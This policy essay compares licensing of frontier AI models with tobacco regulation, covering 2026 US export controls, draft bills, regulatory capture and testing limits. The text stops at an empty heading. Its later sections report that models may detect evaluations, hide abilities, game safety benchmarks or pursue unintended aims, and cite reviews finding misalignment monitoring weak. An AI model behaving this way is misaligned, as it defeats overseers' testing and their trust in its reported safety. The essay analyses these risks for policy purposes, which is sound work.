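No American law requires a licence to release an AI model, but the government controlled the release of several in the summer of 2026. In April Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with advanced hacking abilities. On 2 June President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which asked developers to submit frontier models for a voluntary 30-day review, according to Bloomberg Government's *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The order included a disclaimer that its review provisions did not authorise a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

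Ten days later, on 12 June, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Mythos and to Fable, another Anthropic model, and the public lost access to both. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* recounts these events and quotes the disclaimer to show how quickly the policy changed.

Export controls are a form of licensing. A company needs official permission to send a controlled item abroad and, in many cases, to share it with a foreign national inside the United States. An online service cannot easily tell which of its users are foreign, which is probably why Americans also lost access to the models under a rule about exports. Congress has exempted most export control decisions from the usual court review, so a developer has less chance of overturning one than a vape company has of overturning an FDA refusal.

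On 26 June OpenAI released its new model, GPT-5.6, to a small group of partners instead of the public. The company said that the government had asked for this and knew who the partners were. Altman called it "bad news" and said that OpenAI was working with the government to make the model generally available. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had cleared the model for a broad launch.

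The Center for American Progress argues that the controls on Anthropic were an implicit threat to everyone else. The timing is consistent with that, and OpenAI has said it changed its launch at the government's request. But this is thin evidence for a permanent system, because it comes from two companies in one month, and OpenAI may also have shared the government's concerns or wanted its goodwill. The think tank is a critic of the administration, though it accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. It objects mainly to the secrecy and the lack of legal limits, which it fears could let a president favour friendly companies. It wants Congress to allow only temporary restrictions, with public disclosure, access to the courts and possibly a congressional veto.

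The events do support one premise of the case for licensing, that control over release gives a government leverage. The FDA left thousands of unauthorised e-cigarettes on the shelves for years, but the Commerce Department made a leading AI company withdraw its newest models, and a rival then rearranged its launch. The government had few companies to deal with, all of them American and dependent on its goodwill, and the models ran on computers the companies controlled. It could not have forced the withdrawal of an open-weight model in the same way.

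In early August the administration finished its framework for the voluntary reviews but did not publish it, so outsiders cannot check which models it covers, what a developer has to show or how long a review can last. In a letter that month, several senators asked for clear public standards and argued that a rigorous review process ultimately needs a law (Office of Senator Gillibrand, 2026). They suggested that predictable rules would also help security, because companies would still have reason to build and use trusted American models.

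On 29 September the White House reached a public agreement with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, called the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. In *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, Duball describes it as a four-point plan built around independent audits and internal controls. He took it as a sign that the United States would stick to self-regulation.

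The accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when the companies and the administration's AI task force agreed on the first ones, according to Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026). By 31 December, each company must form an internal team to monitor the safety of its models and hire an outside auditor to do the same. Deadlines for control standards and board reviews follow in January, according to Stan's *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (2026).

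According to *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (Faisal, 2026), a company that misses these dates faces no penalty. The accord is also weaker than a licence because hiring an auditor does not give that auditor the power to stop a release. Companies choose their own auditors, so the auditors may not be independent. Philip Morris had a similar advantage when it examined seized cigarettes itself. The companies may still take the accord seriously, since the government has shown that it can use export controls against a developer whose model worries it.

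### Three bills, none of them law

Congress has so far left all this to the president. House committees approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Senators were then negotiating a draft that would let the government block unsafe models but would also override state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*).

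*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three serious proposals that existed by early December, none of which is law. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system of evaluations and let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws.

| | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stage | Senate bill | Discussion draft | Revised House bill |
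| Sponsors | One Democrat | Two Democrats, one Republican | One Democrat |
| Who tests | Independent organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies | Independent organisations |
| Main control | Approval before each release | Government standards, and tests before internal use or release | No binding federal safety standards, but power to block |

Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December. Under the act, a model could not go on sale until the government had approved it. If the tests were inconclusive, the developer would have to wait or produce better evidence. It is the only one of the three that Hashim and colleagues call a full licensing regime, and they think it would in effect formalise what the administration already does.

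An inconclusive test would have a different result under the FRONTIER Act. The July text relied on published frameworks and outside examiners, and gave the government an emergency power to suspend or restrict a developer's training or deployment. The developer could go ahead unless the government found a reason to intervene. When nobody fully understands a model's dangers, whether the default is to allow or block it may matter more than anything in the detailed standards.

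The SAFE AI Act draft, from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, goes furthest. Government evaluators would work inside the companies and test models against official safety standards. Developers would be liable for unintended actions that their models take against other people. CAISI could also limit how fast a developer's capabilities grow and require human oversight of its research, which would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research. A licence for finished models would not normally give a regulator such control over the pace of development.

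An outline from November includes civil penalties and a promise of due process, and Representative Jacobs's office (2026) describes an emergency power to stop models that pose a "serious and immediate danger". This power would take effect almost at once, but most other measures would take effect after 18 months. Hashim and colleagues call this delay the draft's biggest problem. The delay is nearly as long as the 20 months in which 16 laboratories overtook the original GPT-4. But a new regulator needs time to hire staff and write standards, and 18 months would be quick compared with tobacco regulation. The FDA's deadline for e-cigarette applications came 11 years after it gained authority over tobacco.

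Any of these bills that has not passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will expire, and its sponsors will have to start again. Democrats will control the next Congress, which may help, since they wrote most of the proposals. But they would still need President Trump's signature or a two-thirds majority in both chambers to override his veto.

### Duties without permission

Some American states have passed laws weaker than licensing. California's Senate Bill 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish and follow a safety framework, report serious incidents to the state, and protect employees who raise concerns. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, imposes similar duties, and Illinois passed its own version in 2026. None of these laws requires a developer to get permission before releasing a model.

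The fines are small for such rich companies. IAPP's *A view from DC* reports that state laws cap liability at between $1 million and $3 million, while the federal discussion draft from June would have allowed up to $1 million per violation per day. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 averaged about $185 million a day, so it would earn the maximum state fine in under half an hour. The maximum federal fine for a single violation would cost it about 0.5% of its revenue for as long as the violation lasted. Such fines may embarrass a developer, but they are unlikely to make it delay a profitable model, whereas a licence could.

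The European Union also relies on duties, but has much stronger ways to enforce them. Its AI Act presumes that a model poses a systemic risk if training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the usual American threshold. The developer has to notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, reduce the risks, secure it against theft and report serious incidents, but does not need approval before release. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and it can ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. A government can therefore have the power to remove a dangerous model without requiring approval for every model before release.

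China comes closest to a working licensing system. Since August 2023, companies have had to pass a security assessment and then register any generative AI service that is open to the Chinese public and could influence public opinion. Under official technical guidance, applicants need a bank of at least 2,000 test questions. At least 90% of the sampled answers have to be acceptable, and the service has to refuse at least 95% of a separate list of questions it should not answer. Much of the forbidden material is political.

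Approval can take months. The search company Baidu presented its chatbot, Ernie Bot, in March 2023 but could not open it to the general public until the end of August. Still, the Cyberspace Administration of China had registered 302 services by the end of 2024 and more than 600 by November 2025. That is far more than the 47 developers the OECD counted worldwide, partly because one company can register several services.

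China's experience suggests that governments can license AI even when many companies make it. Chinese officials can process hundreds of applications because they mostly check a service's answers, which applicants can test cheaply and retest after an update. But testing whether a model could help make a biological weapon or evade its developer's control takes much longer and requires scarce experts. The registration rules also apply only to services for the public in China, so they do not prevent a Chinese developer from publishing a model's parameters for the rest of the world to download.

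## Would licensed AI developers shape their own regulation and shut out rivals?

In *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), the economist George Stigler argued that industries usually obtain the regulation they want and benefit from it more than the public does. He wrote that the state can offer a company subsidies, limits on competing products, help keeping prices up, and control over who may enter the market. Licences give a government control over entry. One of Stigler's examples was the US Civil Aeronautics Board, which had not allowed a new major airline since 1938.

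His explanation starts with the uneven spread of gains and losses. Suppose a rule lets five equal companies collect an extra $1 billion a year from 100 million customers. Each company gains $200 million, and each customer loses $10. If a campaign to keep the rule costs $50 million, any one company could pay for it alone and still gain $150 million. Hardly any customer will spend an afternoon writing to a legislator to save $10. With 1,000 equal companies, each would gain only $1 million, and none would pay for the campaign alone. A regulator can watch five firms more easily than 1,000, but five firms can also organise much more easily.

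Regulated companies do not always get what they want. In 1978 Congress began removing the board's control over air routes and fares, although most of the big airlines wanted to keep it. Capture can also happen without bribery. Ball (2025) points out in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* that in a complicated technical field the companies know far more than the officials, and the officials find it hard not to defer to them.

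### The cigarette companies' campaigns

In January 1954, after studies linking smoking to lung cancer had frightened customers, most of the big American cigarette makers signed a joint advertisement in more than 400 newspapers that questioned the evidence and promised money for research. One executive wrote at one point that "doubt is our product." According to Bommasani and colleagues, the companies also backed organisations that kept calling for more studies, so the science looked unsettled long after the main question had been answered.

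Regulation came as a weak national rule that blocked stronger ones. In 1964 the Federal Trade Commission decided to require a warning that smoking could cause death from cancer. The next year, Congress instead required a milder warning that smoking "may be hazardous to your health". The same law preempted, or overrode, state law, so states could not require anything stronger on the pack. It also barred the commission from requiring warnings in advertisements for about four years.

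British tobacco companies faced hardly any legislation for decades. *Why addressing conflicts of interest is essential to progress* (Gilmore, Barry and Fabbri, 2025) describes how governments took advice from a committee that included industry-nominated scientists, and relied on voluntary agreements that the companies regularly broke. The first agreement, in 1972, allowed packs to carry "health hints" such as advice to leave a long stub. Health warnings became compulsory only in 1991, and covered 6% of the pack. A 1989 planning document written for a large tobacco company shows that the industry knew its voluntary codes did not work. The industry valued them because they kept stricter laws away and gave it access to ministers.

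The methods have varied by country. In Indonesia, industry groups lobbied in 2009 against a clause in a health bill that identified tobacco as addictive. Parliament passed the bill with the clause, but the clause was missing by the time the president signed. Amul and colleagues also count 39 lawsuits by the industry against governments in four Southeast Asian countries. Two were against Balanga, a small Philippine city that had tried to create a tobacco-free generation.

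Expose Tobacco's *Global Tobacco Industry Interference Index 2025* (2025) scores 100 countries on how far their governments let the industry influence policy. Between the last two editions, scores worsened in 46 countries and improved in 34. Brunei had the best score, 14, and the Dominican Republic the worst, 98. The United States had the third worst. At least ten governments delayed or dropped tax increases after the industry objected.

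Anti-tobacco groups compile the *2025 Global Tobacco Industry Interference Index* (Assunta and Dela Rosa, 2025) from evidence they can find, so a country with inquisitive journalists may look worse than a secretive one. The index also counts benefits to the industry as interference, though a government may have had other reasons for granting them. Still, large changes in a country's rank probably reflect real changes in interference. New Zealand fell from 2nd place to 53rd in two years, after a new government reversed its tobacco policies.

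Research on tobacco gives no reason to expect that a single large firm would be politically weaker than several. *Hosting the Tobacco Industry Supply Chain and Political Interference* (Hiscock, Alaouie and colleagues, 2023) compared 76 countries' scores for tobacco industry interference. After allowing for national income, countries where at least three of the four transnational companies made tobacco products scored about 13 points worse than countries where none did. But countries with just one such company scored almost the same as those with three or more. The companies may prefer to build factories where the government is already friendly, so the study does not prove that the factories caused the interference.

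### Keeping the industry out of health policy

The FCTC, the tobacco control treaty, includes an unusual remedy. Its Article 5.3 requires governments to protect their tobacco control policies from the industry's commercial interests. WHO's *Guidelines for implementation of Article 5.3*, which the treaty's members adopted in 2008, start from a "fundamental and irreconcilable conflict" between the industry's interests and public health. They advise governments to:

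- meet tobacco companies only when strictly necessary to regulate them, and in public where possible;
- refuse voluntary agreements, and any law or policy that the industry helped to draft;
- keep the industry's employees off bodies that make health policy;
- ban the industry's political donations, or at least require companies to disclose them;
- make officials declare past jobs in the industry and sell any tobacco investments;
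- require companies to report their lobbying, marketing and market shares, with penalties for false information.

Under these rules the companies still have to supply facts, but they lose their part in deciding what to do about them.

Few governments have gone that far. Fooks, Smith and colleagues (2017), in *Controlling corporate influence in health policy making?*, checked 24 of the recommendations in 155 countries and found that governments had put 16% of them into practice, or about four per country on average. Most of this compliance came from general conflict-of-interest rules that governments had introduced independently of the treaty. Measures they adopted because of the treaty usually covered only the health ministry, so a company could lobby the finance or trade ministry instead. The true share may be somewhat higher than 16%, since the researchers relied on documents and few governments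 answered their questions.

More recent reports are a little better. The WHO FCTC Secretariat's *Global progress in implementation of the WHO FCTC* (2025) found that 44% of the governments that reported had measures to limit unnecessary contact with the industry, though only a quarter mentioned significant progress on Article 5.3. Some governments have written detailed rules, such as the joint Nordic guidance for officials published by the Norwegian government. But a written policy may not change much by itself. In *Implementing the World Health Organization*, Bhojani, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) studied 17 Indian states that had adopted such policies and described implementation as "far from desired".

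Gilmore and colleagues call Article 5.3 an essential foundation for progress, and note that Britain combines high compliance with some of the world's most advanced tobacco controls. But a government determined to reduce smoking would probably do both, so this does not show how much the article contributed. New Zealand had the same treaty obligation before and after its change of government.

### Developers in Washington

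Washington lobbyists earned almost $130 million from AI-related work in 2025, with Microsoft, Meta and Google the biggest spenders, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead*. The specialised developers spend less, but their spending is growing fast. In the first quarter of 2026, Anthropic spent $1.6 million on federal lobbying and OpenAI $1 million (Axios, *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter*, 2026), while Meta spent $7.1 million (Fortune, 2026). In the second quarter, Anthropic spent $1.97 million and OpenAI $1.2 million (Quartz, 2026). Anthropic spent more in those six months than in all of 2025, on subjects that included export controls and AI safety standards (Axios, *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights*, 2026).

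The developers could afford far more. Anthropic's lobbying in the second quarter cost about 0.01% of the revenue it earned in the third.

Election spending is much larger. Leading the Future, a political group whose main backers include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, raised about $125 million in 2025. It wants one national AI law to replace state rules, and its first target was Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour stronger AI safeguards. Bloomberg Government's *The Web of Tech Power Fighting to Shape the Future of AI* (2026) describes the whole contest as involving hundreds of millions of dollars.

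The cigarette makers acted together in 1954, whereas rich AI companies and their backers are paying for opposite sides of the debate over regulation. This gives legislators two well-funded sources of information, each with a reason to expose the other's weak arguments. Start-ups and members of the public without lobbyists benefit less. Anthropic and OpenAI both expect to help write the rules, though they disagree about how strict the rules should be.

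Khan examined OpenAI's plan for federal law provision by provision. OpenAI wants Congress to adopt the main duties in existing state laws, override those laws, and strengthen CAISI, the government's AI testing body. CAISI would test each frontier model before release, using methods it developed with the companies. It could not block a release, and a developer could release its model if CAISI missed its deadline. Anthropic's plan, published eight days later, would let the government block or reverse the release of a model that failed its tests. A developer may therefore ask for a regulator with the power to block its models, and that regulator could also be a bigger obstacle to smaller rivals.

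Khan warns that if Congress overrode the state laws before CAISI had working tests, the old rules would disappear years before the new ones functioned. The warning recalls the cigarette law of 1965, though the parallel is loose, since OpenAI wants to copy the state laws into federal law, whereas the cigarette makers got something weaker than states had proposed. Khan also notes that OpenAI defines safety narrowly, as protection against catastrophes such as biological attacks or loss of control. That definition is defensible, but it is also convenient for OpenAI because it leaves out the rules on privacy, fraud and discrimination that cost a business money every day.

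### Would a licence keep newcomers out?

Tom Wheeler, who chaired the Federal Communications Commission from 2013 to 2017, drew on that experience to argue against AI licensing in a piece for Brookings. The commission oversees more than three million licences to use the airwaves. Broadcasters originally accepted duties, such as fairness and a diversity of voices, in return for their licences. Over time the industry got many of these duties weakened or removed but kept its exclusive frequencies. Wheeler thinks an AI licence would be a similar "golden ticket", and would prefer an agency that sets standards for everyone who offers AI.

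Radio licensing shuts out more rivals than AI licensing would have to, because two stations cannot use the same frequency in the same town and the commission has to ration licences. An AI regulator could license every developer that met the standard, as states license every driver who passes the test. Newcomers would then face the cost of qualifying and the wait for a licence.

Suppose the tests, audits and lawyers cost $20 million a year. A company with $50 billion in revenue would spend 0.04% of it on compliance, while one with $100 million would spend 20%. Size thresholds, like those in the FRONTIER bill, spare the second company this cost, but a company's costs jump when it crosses the threshold. Khan compares this to a tollbooth on the way into the frontier group. A start-up that has raised $1 billion for a training run can probably find another $20 million, so the added cost should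 deter few serious challengers at the frontier. It would matter far more if lawmakers set the threshold too low or let it cover older, cheaper models.

Waiting for approval is a bigger handicap for newcomers, because the established companies go on selling approved models while a regulator spends six months on a newcomer's first. The American rules on e-cigarettes had this effect, and the cigarette companies now own most of the authorised brands. An AI law could require the regulator to review first-time applicants first and to publish its tests in advance, so that newcomers could prepare. It should also cover models already on sale, unlike the 2009 tobacco law, which exempted existing cigarettes.

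Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argued in 2023 that licensing would make the industry more concentrated without containing the technology, since training costs keep falling and other people will build similar models anyway. Lawmakers can limit the harm to competition by licensing only models with specific dangerous abilities. Such a licence would protect the public only until unlicensed developers caught up, but a broader one would hurt competition and still not stop them.

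### Who knows enough to judge a model?

A licensing agency also has to understand the models it licenses. In *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* (2024), Neel Guha and colleagues compared licensing with disclosure, registration and audits. They doubted that licensing was feasible, because an agency would need agreed standards for a safe model and staff who could apply them. An agency that lacked either would have to get it from the companies it regulates.

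Carpenter and Ezell's work on approval regulation supports both sides. When approval depends on experiments, a company must produce evidence it might have preferred not to collect, and the regulator decides whether that evidence is good enough. The regulator then depends less on what companies choose to reveal. But Carpenter and Ezell also note that a frontier model is hard to define as a product and that the worst harms are deeply uncertain. If nobody has agreed on the right experiment, the applicant is likely to propose its own. They expect better testing methods and experience with other kinds of regulation to reduce these difficulties, which is a reason to build testing capacity before relying on a licence.

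Independent auditors can help if the companies they audit do not choose or pay them. Esther Duflo and colleagues tested this in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories hired their own pollution auditors. In an experiment published in 2013, they assigned auditors at random to some of the factories, paid them from a central fund and rechecked part of their work. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories went on to pollute less. An AI regulator could assign auditors in the same way, but it would have fewer to choose from because far fewer firms can test a frontier model than can measure factory pollution.

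Khan raises the alternative of having the government assess the developers itself. *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), proposes a compromise. The government would do the testing at first and gradually hand it to approved private firms if a healthy market for them developed, but it would keep the power to act when those firms failed. ARI would let developers advise on the standards but not set them, on the grounds that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have all weakened or sidestepped safety promises they made, within the past two years.

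Fees on the developers could pay for the testers. Under the 2009 tobacco law, companies have paid the FDA $712 million a year since 2019. A 0.1% fee on Anthropic's revenue, at the pace of the third quarter of 2026, would raise $68 million a year (0.001 × $17 billion × 4). Congress gave CAISI's predecessor $10 million in 2024. But fees can create a new kind of dependence. The FDA's drug review fees expire every five years, and the agency negotiates the next round with the drug industry, including targets for how quickly it will work. Tobacco companies have less to bargain over because Congress wrote the amounts they pay into the law.

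Ball doubts that a single government agency would work even then. Congress often underfunds agencies whose work both parties support, such as the office that enforces export controls on chips. AI developers would try to influence a central regulator, and doctors, lawyers and media companies might also press it to hold back products that compete with them. Ball therefore proposes that the government authorise several private bodies to certify developers who choose to take part. Certified developers would get protection from lawsuits over what their customers did with their models.

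Competing certifiers would be harder for one interest group to capture, but a developer might pick the most lenient one. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks could shop among credit rating agencies for the best grade on their mortgage bonds. Ball's proposal includes safeguards against this, but to use them the government would have to identify lax certifiers, which would take much of the expertise that the private certifiers were meant to supply.

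### When the government has favourites

Wide discretion over releases can also let officials control companies, the reverse of what Stigler worried about. The Center for American Progress gives hypothetical examples of what the Trump administration could do under its unpublished framework for frontier models. The administration could give the Republican National Committee early access to a new model before an election and refuse the Democrats. It could hold back one company's model while approving a rival's, perhaps one in which the president's family had invested. Or it could secretly demand changes to a model's political content before allowing its release.

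A threat to a company's licence can put pressure on it even if the government never carries out the threat. In 1972 President Nixon, angry about The Washington Post's Watergate coverage, predicted in private that the company would have trouble renewing its television licences. Within months, groups that included some of his supporters challenged the company's licences for two Florida stations, and its share price fell by about half. The company kept both stations, and the newspaper continued its reporting. An AI developer with one main product and worried investors might give in to similar pressure.

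One safeguard the think tank proposes, public disclosure, would make favouritism harder to hide. But a full account of why a model is dangerous could help attackers, so judges or legislators would have to see some of the evidence in confidence. Courts can correct an arbitrary decision, but possibly only after the developer has lost its lead.

A congressional override would be hard to use. Under the Supreme Court's 1983 decision in *INS v. Chadha*, Congress can reverse an executive decision only by passing a law, which the president can veto. A time limit on restrictions looks stronger. If a restriction ended after 60 days unless the government persuaded a court to extend it, officials would have to produce their evidence quickly and would no longer benefit from delay.

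Some protections against capture make favouritism worse. An agency that refuses to talk to developers cannot easily explain why it denied one a licence, and a developer without friends in government has few other ways to find out. Published records of meetings and written reasons for each decision help with both capture and favouritism.

### An Article 5.3 for AI

Gilmore and colleagues argue that tobacco companies' conflict of interest comes from their aim of maximising profits, and that the product determines only how much harm follows. By that reasoning, AI developers should not take part in deciding policy on their models, though officials might consult them about how to implement it.

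A regulator that avoided AI developers would know too little to license them, because the developers hold most of the knowledge. Cigarette companies kept secrets too, but doctors could still show that smoking kills by comparing smokers with non-smokers. Nobody outside an AI developer can test an unreleased model without the developer's cooperation. Khan adds that the government also lacks the latest testing methods and the talent, though it could acquire both.

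The tobacco guidelines do not require that much distance, since they allow necessary contact and expect companies to supply information. An AI version could keep their separation between giving evidence and making decisions:

| Tobacco guideline | Possible AI rule | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Contact only when strictly necessary | Frequent technical contact, with published records | Some details would help attackers |
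| No policy that the industry helped to draft | Officials write the draft and companies comment in public | Officials must know enough to write it |
| No industry employees on policy bodies | Company experts give evidence but do not vote | Independent experts are scarce |
| No voluntary agreements | Voluntary agreements end once a law takes effect | Congress has not passed one |
| Ban or disclose political donations | Disclose all political spending | American courts protect most independent spending |

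Staffing may be the hardest part of keeping the regulator independent. Many of the people who can test a frontier model have worked for a developer or own shares in one, and permanently barring anyone with those ties would exclude most of them. The regulator could instead make staff sell their shares, keep them out of decisions about a former employer, and have them wait a year or two after leaving before they join a developer. Outside advisers can have ties to developers too. Wheeler's article carries a notice that Google, Meta and Microsoft donate to Brookings, along with an assurance that no donation influenced it.

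The rules would also have to bind agencies other than the one that issues licenses. Tobacco companies got around health ministries by going to finance and trade ministries, and AI developers could turn to even more agencies, because the Defense Department buys their models and the Commerce Department promotes their exports. A limited Article 5.3 for AI looks workable if it covers the whole government and the government first pays for its own testers. Without those testers, officials could publish a record of every meeting with a developer but could not check what the developer told them.

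## Which differences between cigarettes and AI capabilities matter for licensing?

Cigarettes are now tightly regulated and AI is not, but this difference alone is not enough to reject the comparison, because tobacco was concentrated long before it was regulated. Three companies already dominated American cigarettes in 1913, and for most of the twentieth century a few rich companies sold a deadly product under very few rules. The first pack warning came in 1966, and the FDA gained authority over cigarettes in 2009.

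The lack of rules for AI therefore doesn't affect whether a licence could work, though a long delay could weaken it, as the 2009 exemption for existing cigarettes did. Differences between the products themselves matter more.

### Copies and chips

A shipping container holds about 10 million cigarettes, enough to supply 1,400 pack-a-day smokers for a year. To supply twice as many, a smuggler needs a second container, and customs officers can find either one with a scanner. An AI model with 500 billion parameters, at two bytes each, takes up one terabyte, which a one-gigabit-per-second connection can send in just over two hours. The sender still has the original, and every recipient can make more copies at almost no cost.

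*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) describes the US government's failed attempt in the 1970s to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm. Taxes run into the same problem, because a government can tax each pack of cigarettes as it leaves the factory, but nobody counts the copies of a file.

Licensing cannot control a model whose parameters are already public, because anyone can copy them. Computing technology also crosses borders easily, as Bommasani and colleagues point out, whereas the United States can regulate its cigarette market despite some smuggling.

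If a model stays on its developer's computers, AI is in some ways easier to control than tobacco, because training needs so many specialised chips that the data centre would be hard to hide. Training a 500-billion-parameter model with about 1.2 × 10^26 operations would keep 39,000 chips busy for about 90 days. At 1.4 kilowatts per chip, including cooling, the data centre would draw about 54 megawatts, roughly as much as 45,000 American homes.

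AI developers have far fewer suppliers than cigarette makers, who can buy leaf from farmers in more than 100 countries. Sastry and colleagues put Nvidia's share of the market for data-centre AI chips at over 90%, and Nvidia in turn depends on TSMC and ASML. Governments could use this bottleneck to keep a register of advanced chips, make cloud companies report large training runs, or require several parties to consent before a risky run starts. Sastry and colleagues offer these as options and disagree among themselves about which are desirable.

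Controlling chips is much less effective once training is over. The one-terabyte model fits on eight chips with 140 gigabytes of memory each, while training it took nearly 5,000 times as many chips, so an inspector would struggle to find a single stolen copy. Sastry and colleagues also warn that more efficient training will erode the controls, that small specialised models can be dangerous, and that monitoring everyone's computing could expose private information and concentrate power. They would exempt small-scale computing.

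Hosted access gives a regulator another point of control. Customers send requests to a data centre and never receive the parameters, so the developer can cut off one customer or all of them. The public lost access to Mythos and Fable this way in June 2026. A cigarette company cannot disable a pack it has already sold. Developers can also choose who gets access first, and the nearest equivalent in tobacco is an age limit. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were releasing models to selected partners before everyone else.

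These controls only work if the developer uses them. Anthropic has filters meant to stop its models from helping anyone make a biological weapon. The filters did not run on contractors' chats for eleven months, until April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, which draws on Anthropic's own risk report. A licence would have to let the regulator check such safeguards for itself.

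### An approval can go out of date

A cigarette stays the same after it passes review, and its maker needs another review to change it, but an AI model can gain abilities after release if its developer trains it further or customers connect it to new tools. When the model's parameters are public, outsiders can also train it, and Sastry and colleagues note that even cheap changes can make a model less safe.

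Small gains in a model's accuracy at each step can greatly raise its success rate on long tasks. Suppose a task takes 50 steps, a model gets each step right 95% of the time, and one mistake ruins the attempt. The model succeeds about 8% of the time (0.95^50). If a new tool then lets it check its work and raises its accuracy to 99% a step, it succeeds about 61% of the time (0.99^50). Customers would then have a model that usually succeeds at a task it nearly always failed when the regulator approved it. Real models can recover from some mistakes, so the change may be less abrupt in practice.

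AI models can still be licensed, but because they can change after approval, the licence should also oblige the company to report important changes and test the model again. OpenAI already has a similar rule. According to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, OpenAI's framework calls for updates if a model's capabilities change materially or new integrations raise the risk. Pesticide law may be a better guide here than tobacco law, because American regulators re-evaluate approved pesticides as the science changes.

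Repeat testing would be easier because there are few leading developers. METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI models, had ten business days of access to Anthropic's Mythos 5.1 for a pre-release assessment. If three developers each updated a model every month and every update needed a test of that length, two testing teams could keep up. But ten days may be far too short for a thorough test.

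### What a test can establish before release

Tobacco regulators can measure the harm they want to prevent. Bommasani and colleagues cite a 1954 American Cancer Society study that found a 52% higher death rate among smokers. Researchers could detect this only because millions of people had already smoked for decades. The most serious AI harms, such as an engineered epidemic or a model that escapes human control, are uncertain and could follow a single release. An AI regulator therefore has to rely on tests because it cannot wait for data on deaths.

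Tests provide weak evidence about rare failures. If a model fails each task independently with probability *p*, its chance of completing *n* tasks without a failure is (1 − *p*)^*n*, which falls to 5% when *n* is about 3/*p*. A tester therefore needs about three million tasks without a failure to be 95% confident that the failure rate is below one in a million. If customers gave the model 100 million tasks a day, a failure rate of one in a million would still mean about 100 failures a day. Most would probably be minor, but a single failure could cause a catastrophe.

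The calculation also assumes that the model behaves the same way in tests as in use. Even for cigarettes, test results did not match use. From 1967 the Federal Trade Commission measured tar with a machine that took a standard puff once a minute. Manufacturers added tiny ventilation holes to filters, which diluted the smoke the machine drew in. Smokers covered the holes with their lips or fingers and drew harder, so a "light" cigarette could give them far more tar than its rating.

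An AI model may do well in a test because it has detected the test. Bommasani and colleagues report evidence that models can often tell when someone is evaluating them. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) accepts that this may be more common than the company believes. It also acknowledges that the company's models might have hidden abilities, that their behaviour might change suddenly as they grow, and that some misbehaviour might appear only in particular circumstances.

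Testers also run out of hard enough tasks. In June 2026, METR (2026) gave 38 of its hardest software tasks to Mythos 5. The model solved some that no public model METR had evaluated had solved, so the tests could not establish an upper limit on its abilities. METR still judged that Mythos 5 probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. For Mythos 5.1, METR relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and an interview. Anthropic could also review and edit the summary.

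METR's October review covered misalignment, in which a model pursues aims that its developer did not intend. Anthropic had claimed that the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment was low as of July. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) thought this was probably right, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version suggested to them that its monitoring was weaker than outsiders would think.

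Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight. They worked only from Anthropic's internal report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it removed nothing. Their reasoning still implies that if a model is safe mainly because it is weak, its approval for a license is little evidence that a stronger successor would be safe.

METR had much more access in November, when it examined whether AI was speeding up AI research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative for its conclusions, saying this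 protected information that could help other developers advance faster. A regulator could demand to see such evidence, but the public would have to take the regulator's decision on trust.

More access would not solve the whole problem. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) writes that nobody has a settled method for measuring whether a powerful model might try to undermine human control. Good scores on safety benchmarks may mean only that the model learned to game them in training. She worries that people are discussing how to audit safety claims before anyone knows how to make claims that an auditor could check.

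Because of these limits, nobody could justify certifying a model as safe, but a regulator could still have grounds to refuse a licence. A model that breaks into a well-defended network during a test clearly has that ability, while a failed attempt may only mean that the testers did not find the right approach. The regulator could therefore refuse or restrict a model that shows a dangerous ability, and give other models temporary permission that starts with a few customers and requires monitoring.

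### Safe use instead of less use

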